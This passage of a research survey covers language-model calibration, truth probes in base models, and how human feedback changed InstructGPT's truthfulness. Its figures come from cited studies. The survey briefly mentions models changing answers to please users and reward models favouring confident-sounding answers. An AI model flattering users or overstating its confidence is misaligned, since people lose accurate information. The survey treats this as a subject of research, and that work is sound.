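Going below 60% would not help, since the loss rises back to 0.693 at 50%. To get from 70% to 60%, the model would multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by about 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. That turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.45 and 0.3, which rescale to 60% and 40%. The loss falls by the same amount however many wordings there are.

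Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its top answer and $a$ the share of cases in which that answer is right, and multiply the probability of the top answer by $e^{\varepsilon}$ before rescaling. The loss becomes

$$L(\varepsilon) = L(0) + \ln\!\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon}\big) - a\,\varepsilon, \qquad L'(0) = c - a$$

If $c$ is larger than $a$, a small step down lowers the loss, and if $c$ is smaller, a small step up lowers it. Because the curve is convex, no step of any size lowers the loss when $c$ equals $a$. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence can reduce its loss.

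The theorem doesn't guarantee that training ever reaches that point. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model can easily learn. (The argument that keeps the gap $\delta$ small in the theorem on pretraining errors relies on much the same idea.) They argue that this improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer, though it needn't predict which answer is right. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" less likely, it has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, where the options might be "It's" and "The". They prove weaker versions of these two steps, so the full mechanism remains a conjecture with experimental support.

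### Where calibration holds and where it breaks

The conjecture implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they tested were calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others, unlike in the multiple-choice tests.

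It gives no reason to expect calibration from a model that developers trained with something other than prediction loss, which covers RLHF, DPO and rewards for correct answers. Many post-trained models were indeed miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the difference can be:

| Model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Step by step |
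|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors around 0.95 may partly reflect problems with format. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be much larger than its share of wrong answers, so these models must have been wrong about 95% of the time. Qwen models sometimes started reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers used a rough rule about length to filter out such responses. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are probably a better guide, and they are still more than fifteen times as large as the base models' errors.

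Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should harm calibration less than preference training does. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was much worse.

Another family of models gave a different result. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Olmo2-7B's calibration on TriviaQA questions at successive stages of post-training. The calibration error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so most of the final error was present before any preference training. The study measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a single answer, rather than by repeated sampling, so the two studies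 don't directly contradict each other. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will stay calibrated on questions unlike those in its training examples. Supervised fine-tuning affects calibration less than preference training does by one measure, but calling it harmless would be too strong.

Human raters are evidently not the only source of overconfidence. Olmo2's last stage used automatic checks instead of human preferences, and its error still went up slightly. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists right-or-wrong rewards among the causes of poor calibration. These rewards give a correct guess the same score as a correct answer the model was sure of.

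Reasoning step by step should break calibration even in base models, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The base models in the table were underconfident when they reasoned, with calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.23. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a school maths problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If that happens on almost every problem, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is around 60%.

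Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained these weights to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where this prediction was easy to learn and poorly calibrated where it was hard, mainly in the step-by-step tests. Because the procedure never uses the correct answers, researchers could use it to identify likely poor calibration on questions that have no answer key.

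### Being calibrated and tracking the facts

A model can be calibrated and still be wrong almost every time, like the one guessing at Anna Weber's birthday, and its confidence may also fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. One reports 70% confidence in every answer. The other reports 90% on half of its answers and 50% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is better (lower) for the second model, at 0.17 against 0.21. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a developer can push the ECE towards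 zero by having a model report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

*BAS* (2026), which examines how useful models' stated confidence is for making decisions, reports a similar result. On SimpleQA, the models typically had calibration errors of 60% to 90%. Adjusting their stated confidence using questions with known answers reduced the errors to low single digits. But their usefulness scores rose only from well below zero to about zero, for example from −3.86 to 0.001 for GPT-4o-mini. The adjustment removed the models' overconfidence but didn't make them much better at telling which of their answers were correct.

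A deeper problem is that prediction loss trains a model to match what people write, whether or not it is true. If 70% of people who write about cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, a model calibrated to the text will be 70% confident in the myth. On a set of such questions, its top answers would have 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. A model calibrated to text is therefore calibrated about the world only where the text is reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit. Their argument covers questions that resemble the training text, and they say that TruthfulQA, which includes popular misconceptions, falls outside it.

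The base models tested were calibrated when scored against correct answers. One likely reason is that most of what people write about trivia and maths is right. The prompt may also have helped, because it included five questions with correct answers, and a text that starts that way will probably have a correct answer to the sixth.

Kadavath and colleagues found, surprisingly, that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options by letter. Larger models also did no worse than smaller ones in that format, although they did do worse when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities of answers that the prompt didn't list. This may be because a lettered list looks like an exam, and exam answers are more accurate than everyday remarks. By contrast, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on MMLU but only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. So a base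 model's probabilities seem to estimate what a certain kind of document would say, which is close to estimating the truth if the document is reliable enough.

The estimate may even depend on how the question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, paraphrased questions such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" Models can give quite different spreads of answers to two versions of the same question, so their confidence on one version partly depends on its wording. Sampling across several paraphrases gave a measure of uncertainty that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

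### Whether post-training erases the estimate

A model can be poorly calibrated after post-training and still have an accurate internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose it puts an 80% probability on Canberra being the capital of Australia. A helpful assistant should then answer "Canberra" every time, rather than "Sydney" one time in five. If we ask it 50 times and measure its confidence by how often it gives the same answer, it appears 100% confident. Over many questions like this it is right 80% of the time, so its measured calibration error is 0.2, even though its internal estimates are accurate. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small, RLHF encourages the model to give its most likely answer every time.

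In an example from Hu and colleagues, a prompt says that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A post-trained model can repeat that figure correctly if asked, but when it has to generate the flips, the probabilities it uses don't match 70%. A base model's samples do reveal its estimate, because it hasn't been trained to favour one answer.

Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that the estimate survives RLHF. Their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. This divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options by 2.5, so a model that gives one option 97% and the other 3% ends up at about 80% and 20%. Since the same temperature worked for all three tests, and changing it can't alter the order in which a model ranks the options, RLHF had apparently exaggerated the models' preferences in a fairly uniform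 way. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

Tan and colleagues looked inside newer models for an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. They fitted a linear map from a post-trained model's last layer of internal activity to the base model's last layer, then used the base model's output layer to calculate how probable the post-trained model's answer was. They fitted the map using only questions and the model's own answers, without telling it which answers were right. On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.212 to 0.031 for Olmo2-7B, from 0.173 to 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.341 to 0.139 for Qwen2.5-7B. The map worked about as well on datasets it had not been fitted to. A single linear map is too small to store the answers to thousands of new questions, so the post-trained model's activity must still have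 contained much of the information.

Picking the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation, however, because a model that had only switched to its best answer could still say "about 80%" when asked how sure it was. Post-trained models often can't do this well. In tests by Tan and colleagues, their stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.287. Stating confidence as a number is a separate skill, and a base model might be no better at it, but reward models may also make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such rewards learns to sound more confident than its own estimate warrants.

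### Restoring and preserving calibration

Developers can recalibrate a finished model if they have enough questions with known answers, as in *BAS*. If they don't, they can use the base model as a reference. An earlier method chose a temperature that brought the post-trained model's confidence close to the base model's, using only questions on which both gave the same answer. Including the disagreements tended to push the temperature too high and make the model underconfident. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the disagreements but weights each one according to how much support the post-trained model's answer gets from its base model and other pretrained models. This gave lower average errors than the earlier method in nearly all their tests on medical and maths questions.

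These methods can only be as good as the base model's own estimates, which are less reliable on some datasets than on TriviaQA. When Tan and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B directly score the post-trained version's answers, the calibration error was 0.031 on TriviaQA, 0.246 on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), and 0.296 on SQuAD (another set of factual questions). The post-trained model's own probabilities were much less accurate on the last two, with errors of 0.453 and 0.526.

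Another approach is to preserve calibration during reinforcement learning by making it part of the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this for confidence in an answer's meaning. It compares its method with RLCR, an existing method that combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question. If only correctness is rewarded, the average reward is 0.6 whatever confidence the model states. Subtracting the Brier score reduces the average to 0.36 when the stated confidence is 60% and to 0.20 when it is 100%, so overconfidence lowers the reward.

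There is little public evidence on whether the leading developers do anything like this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

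## Do base models tell true statements from false ones internally?

Researchers can often tell from a base model's internal activity whether it is processing a true statement or a false one, with accuracy above 95% in the best cases. This information is present before any rater has judged the model's answers. But the methods for extracting it fail on some statements that people would find just as easy to judge. The experiments also haven't ruled out that these methods detect what people generally say, which for most facts is the same as what is true.

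### How a probe works

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. A probe takes one of these lists as input, not the sentence itself, and estimates whether the sentence is true.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on perhaps a thousand statements whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the activation at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so only the end of a sentence can reflect all of it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then simply average the activations of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and those of the false ones, $\mu^-$. The difference between the averages is the truth direction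 $\theta$, and the probe scores a new activation by how far it lies along that direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation minus the overall average, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns differences in reward into probabilities in RLHF. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The truth direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. If a new statement has the activation (2.6, 4), subtracting the overall average of (2, 1) gives (0.6, 3). Its score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the probe gives it a 77% chance of being true.

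Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until it best separates the labelled examples. This can tilt the direction away from the one the model uses, to compensate for an unrelated feature that overlaps with truth.

When a probe is trained on statements about cities, high accuracy on new statements about cities is weak evidence that it detects truth, since it may have learned something specific to cities. Researchers usually check this by training the probe on one topic and testing it on another, such as the meanings of Spanish words.

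### Searching without labels

People have to label the statements for this kind of training, so their mistakes can get into a probe just as they get into a reward model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by looking for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

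Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Neither term of the loss uses the correct answer. The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could minimise that term by assigning 50% to everything, so the other term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

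Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Only one of the five, GPT-J, was a plain next-token predictor. The others had also been trained on labelled tasks. On GPT-J, CCS scored 61.7% and the model's own answers 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained with labels reached 78.1% on GPT-J, so CCS missed most of the information that the probe found.

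Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to see whether a model would copy the errors. UnifiedQA did, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This is a good example of a model that has an answer and doesn't give it. However, the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, and UnifiedQA isn't a base model.

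CCS did worse on LLaMA 30b, a larger base model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simple statements and their negations and got accuracies between 50% and 57%, even though the loss was low. The last-layer probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04, although about half of each kind were true.

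Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each version to prevent this, but that evidently wasn't enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general problem that once the most prominent difference between the two versions is gone, CCS finds the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

A better subtraction might fix that, but it wouldn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection, that truth isn't the only property with this logical structure. For example, the chance that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the chance that it isn't add up to one, as they do for any property. Consistency narrows down what a probe might have found, but it doesn't show that the probe found truth.

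### Truth and probable text

A text predictor might represent how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true. True sentences are usually more probable, so a probe meant to detect truth could easily pick up probability instead. Marks and Tegmark designed their experiments to separate the two, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, apparently the base versions.

To choose where to probe the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence shifted the model's answer towards "true", so they placed their probes there.

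Negating statements can reverse the correlation between their truth and the probability a model gives them. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though that answer makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, −0.63 for the negated versions, and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words.

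Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on text unrelated to facts that ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. This probe did well on datasets where true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where they tend to be less probable. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated statements about Spanish words than probes trained only on the original city statements. Adding negations shouldn't produce this improvement if the probes detect only probability.

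The researchers then changed the model's activations to test whether its answers would change too. They had the model label Spanish translations as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations for the false ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. With the difference-of-means direction, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, and the reverse change, from true to false, scored 0.97. The direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the same statements about as accurately. A probe can therefore be accurate without identifying what the model uses to label statements.

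The direction derived from probable and improbable text classified truth poorly, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same intervention experiment. This is probably because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these translations. The classification results therefore separate truth from probability better than the interventions do.

The results also depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, both separated in the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

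### Why predicting text would teach a model to encode truth

Pretraining doesn't explicitly train a model to judge whether a sentence is true, so something else must explain why it would track truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that the reason is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to add that the Earth is flat. A model that has detected one falsehood can therefore predict the next one better. This explanation resembles Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas, but it doesn't require reliable authors to share a style.

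The direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles with labels for the events they mention. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an event happened, so an article that correctly reports that a meeting didn't take place contains a "certainly false" event without making a false statement.

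Their case rests more on a toy model. Each training example has two facts, such as "the capital of France, Paris" and "Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose $\rho$ is 80% and there are 1,000 possible answers. A model that ignores the first fact should give the correct second answer a probability of about 80% and spread the rest evenly, for an average loss of 1.88. A model that checks the first answer can tell the reliable examples from the random ones. It can then be certain about the reliable ones and spread its probability evenly over all answers in the others, which reduces its loss to 1.38. When there are many possible answers, the saving approaches

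$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

which is 0.50 here. The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are reliable, and it falls to zero when all of them are. So the errors in a training text, which teach a model to repeat falsehoods, also give it a reason to learn which statements are false.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer network tells true statements from false ones. When the network processes "France", it adds the expected answer, Paris, to a running total and subtracts France. When it processes the answer given, it subtracts that answer and adds the matching country. In the simplest case, everything cancels after "France, Paris". After "France, Rome", the total is Paris − France − Rome + Italy. If these four vectors each have length 1 and are all at right angles, the total has length 2.

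The network then rescales its activation to a fixed length. If nothing remains from the first fact, the expected answer to the second takes up more of the rescaled activation than it would otherwise, and the network predicts it with more confidence. The rescaling also creates the truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from false at the first answer in this network.

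In a version where the whole network was trained, with 512 subjects and 99% reliable examples, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The direction appeared later when 99.9% of the examples were reliable, and did not appear when all of them were. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences also learned the facts before the truth direction.

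They then tested Llama-3-8B, a base model pretrained on ordinary text, on sentences about which language a person speaks. A linear probe separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. As their account predicts, the model was also less likely to complete a statement correctly when false sentences came before it. With two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than with two true ones.

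Finally, they took the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11, multiplied it by three and added it to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects the model's predictions, as well as being detectable in its activations.

This evidence all concerns one kind of fact, so the 95% doesn't show whether the same direction works for capitals or chemistry. Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that a large model uses exactly the toy network's mechanism, and offer it as one way a truth direction can arise. The toy network does show that a truth direction can arise without anyone marking statements right or wrong.

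*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) also provides some evidence on when this happens during real pretraining. It trained probes on 360 checkpoints using TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions. The probes' accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated until the end.

### Negation, difficulty and wording

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels on LLaMA 30b. They reimplemented a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that uses small neural networks instead of a single direction. Trained on other topics, these probes classified scientific facts with about 82% accuracy. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", one probe's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy only to 57%.

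Marks and Tegmark had more success with negation, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, suggest that the choice of layer matters. They studied four post-trained models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. It misclassified almost every negated statement between layers 4 and 10, but handled them well by the middle layers. In the early layers it was probably detecting whether a city and a country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false.

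That can't fully explain the failure on LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only its last few layers. They also used a base model and a more flexible probe, and they probed at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these might explain the difference.

Poulis and colleagues then tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They measured how often a probe scores a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model had some of the information, but not along the direction that worked for short lists. In arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation and much worse with two or three.

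Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. However, probes trained on arithmetic worked better on facts about cities when the prompt asked for a judgment. Even without an instruction, context can matter. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), a premise placed before a statement could change how a probe classified it.

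These results limit any claim that a model has one truth direction for every purpose. They are less informative about base models, because Poulis and colleagues chose post-trained models for their ability to follow instructions. The researchers also didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. The probes may have done poorly on longer sums only because models of 2 to 9 billion parameters couldn't work them out without writing down the steps.

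Rewording statements can make probes fail even when the task stays the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from a probe's failure to transfer. In all ten models, including the base version of OLMo 7B, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew less like ordinary writing. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this happened even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. This suggests that the models don't store each fact independently of its wording.

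A probe may fail to transfer even when the model has a general truth direction, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others, but it scored about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to please a user. This gap was smaller in the base version. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so there was a general direction that probes trained on narrower data had missed. To find it, researchers need labelled examples of every kind, and they may still miss a kind they haven't thought of.

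### What would make it a belief

Some critics think the search is misguided. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selects for reproduction, and people track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether tracking truth helps a model predict text is an empirical question, and the toy model shows one way it could.

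An accurate probe isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't what the uncle believes. A probe can likewise classify statements accurately by using information in a way that the model never does.

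Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore set out four criteria, which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
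- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Truth directions in base models do best on accuracy, at least for simple facts. They seem weakest on coherence, given the trouble with negation and typos. Marks and Tegmark's transfer results support uniformity in the larger LLaMA-2 models, across a small range of subjects.

The interventions on LLaMA-2 and Llama-3-8B are good evidence of use, but only for statements about translations and the languages people speak. When Ying and colleagues added their general direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model, it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the directions specific to one kind of data strengthened it. The model may therefore not use the direction that generalises best. None of these studies identifies a single direction that meets all four criteria.

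### True or widely believed

People can label only statements whose truth they already know. Nearly all such statements are also widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Marks and Tegmark concede that their experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

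The toy model doesn't remove the doubt, because its "true" answer is the one that appears most often with each subject. If people wrote that Sydney was Australia's capital more often than they named Canberra, the same mechanism would treat Canberra as the error. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore explain only how a model could learn to recognise departures from the usual answer.

Misconceptions offer a better test because they are false but widely believed. Haller and colleagues' probe separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions well above chance before they altered the wording. But the model was post-trained, and the probe had learned from labelled answers to similar questions, so it could have picked up the style of a debunking. The probes on pretraining checkpoints also used labels from TruthfulQA. A stricter test would use a base model, training the probe on undisputed facts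 and then applying it to popular myths. Wen and colleagues observed abrupt changes in how base models label surprising truths, which suggests that the result might depend on the checkpoint.

A probe also can't recover facts that the model lacks. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) took probes trained on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' outputs often didn't match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would take it back. They seem to reflect the model's own estimate of whether the answer is true, which can be wrong. The model may have no estimate for a fact that its training text never gives, such as Anna Weber's birthday. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises probes for sorting every statement into true or false, including those the model has no basis for judging.

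A successful probe on a base model shows that training on text prediction alone gave the model information that separates true statements from false ones, at least for facts that the training text mostly gets right. When the model writes something false, it may still have the information needed to answer correctly. But the probe can't show whether the model tracks the fact itself or what reliable sources say. These differ only when the sources are wrong, and then the people labeling the statements are likely to be wrong too.

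## When has human feedback made models more truthful?

Human feedback has made several models better at rejecting popular misconceptions, sometimes much better. Its effect on how often models invent details is more mixed, and there is little evidence that it teaches them new facts. It seems mostly to have changed which of their existing answers the models give. That would fit the finding that base models can often separate true statements from false ones internally.

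### InstructGPT, stage by stage

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the classic case of human feedback making a model more truthful. OpenAI trained GPT-3 first on example answers written by contractors, then on the contractors' comparisons of model answers, in which they prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the truthfulness of InstructGPT and GPT-3 in two ways. In closed tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only the text supplied, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

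Both results compare a base model with a finished one, so they don't show whether the example answers or the comparisons made the difference. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, gave results for each stage, combined across model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in closed tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
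| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The announcement's 17.2% differs slightly from the paper's 21%, but the stages rank in the same order with either figure. Demonstrations account for the whole fall in invented content, and RLHF then more than doubled the rate. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, demonstrations had almost no effect and RLHF doubled the score.

Example answers can quite easily show a model how to keep to the supplied text. Training on comparisons could weaken this habit, because a rater may prefer a fuller summary and miss a detail that the model made up. The model trained only on demonstrations may also have written very short answers, which gave it less opportunity to make things up. Ouyang and colleagues suspected it of writing such short answers when it did unusually well in their tests for toxic language. Contractors did the labelling, so the 17.2%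 includes only the inventions they noticed.

Comparisons may correct misconceptions better than demonstrations do because they use the model's own mistakes. Besides showing the model a good answer, as a demonstration does, a comparison can rank that answer above a myth the model would otherwise have repeated.

The paper breaks down the TruthfulQA results by model size, using an automatic judge. These are the figures for the smallest and largest models:

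| Stage | 1.3 billion parameters: true | True and informative | 175 billion parameters: true | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2% | 19.3% | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After demonstrations | 32.4% | 26.7% | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF alone | 54.6% | 52.4% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF mixed with text prediction (InstructGPT) | 29.7% | 28.5% | 71.2% | 68.9% |

After training on demonstrations, the largest model gave true answers far more often, but the share of answers that were both true and informative barely rose. Most of the gain must have come from noncommittal answers. After RLHF, almost all the true answers also counted as informative.

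The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size, and Ouyang and colleagues report the same exception in their human evaluations. But RLHF alone raised that model's score to 54.6%. The final version did worse because OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training to stop RLHF from damaging other abilities, such as translation. Text prediction rewards a model for repeating common mistakes, so it may have undone the gain from RLHF. It is less clear why the same change lowered the largest model's score by only about four points.

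### Hedges that passed for truth

The automatic scores in that table are too high. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, explained why in a 2022 post comparing new models on the test. (Hilton had also worked on InstructGPT.) The automatic judge was a version of GPT-3 trained on human verdicts, and its verdicts matched people's about 90% of the time on earlier models. InstructGPT's answers were longer and had more caveats. Caveats had tended to accompany true answers in the judge's training data, so the judge was more likely to rate answers containing them as true. It also seemed to credit answers for information they mentioned without asserting.

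When people scored a random sample of the answers, InstructGPT scored lower than it had in the paper OpenAI released that January. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains in human evaluations as small but significant. The improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that had not been selected to fool GPT-3.

Some of InstructGPT's caveats were false. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately because it depended on factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density, then listed some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. This was much better than GPT-3's answer, but the caveat was wrong because a cannonball at high speed would almost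 certainly smash the pumpkin.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their model hedges partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned the same preference. Rewarding hedges because they sound careful makes the model less likely to state falsehoods, but also less likely to state truths plainly.

InstructGPT could also sound careful while accepting a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state, but added that there was no hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

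Progress was slower on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where hedging doesn't help. Larger InstructGPT models did better than smaller ones, whereas larger GPT-3 models did worse. But if the improvement had continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as GPT-3, would have scored only 48%, compared with an estimated 95% for people. Evans, Lin and Hilton extrapolated from only three model sizes, and they expected faster progress than this.

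### Raters who could check the answer

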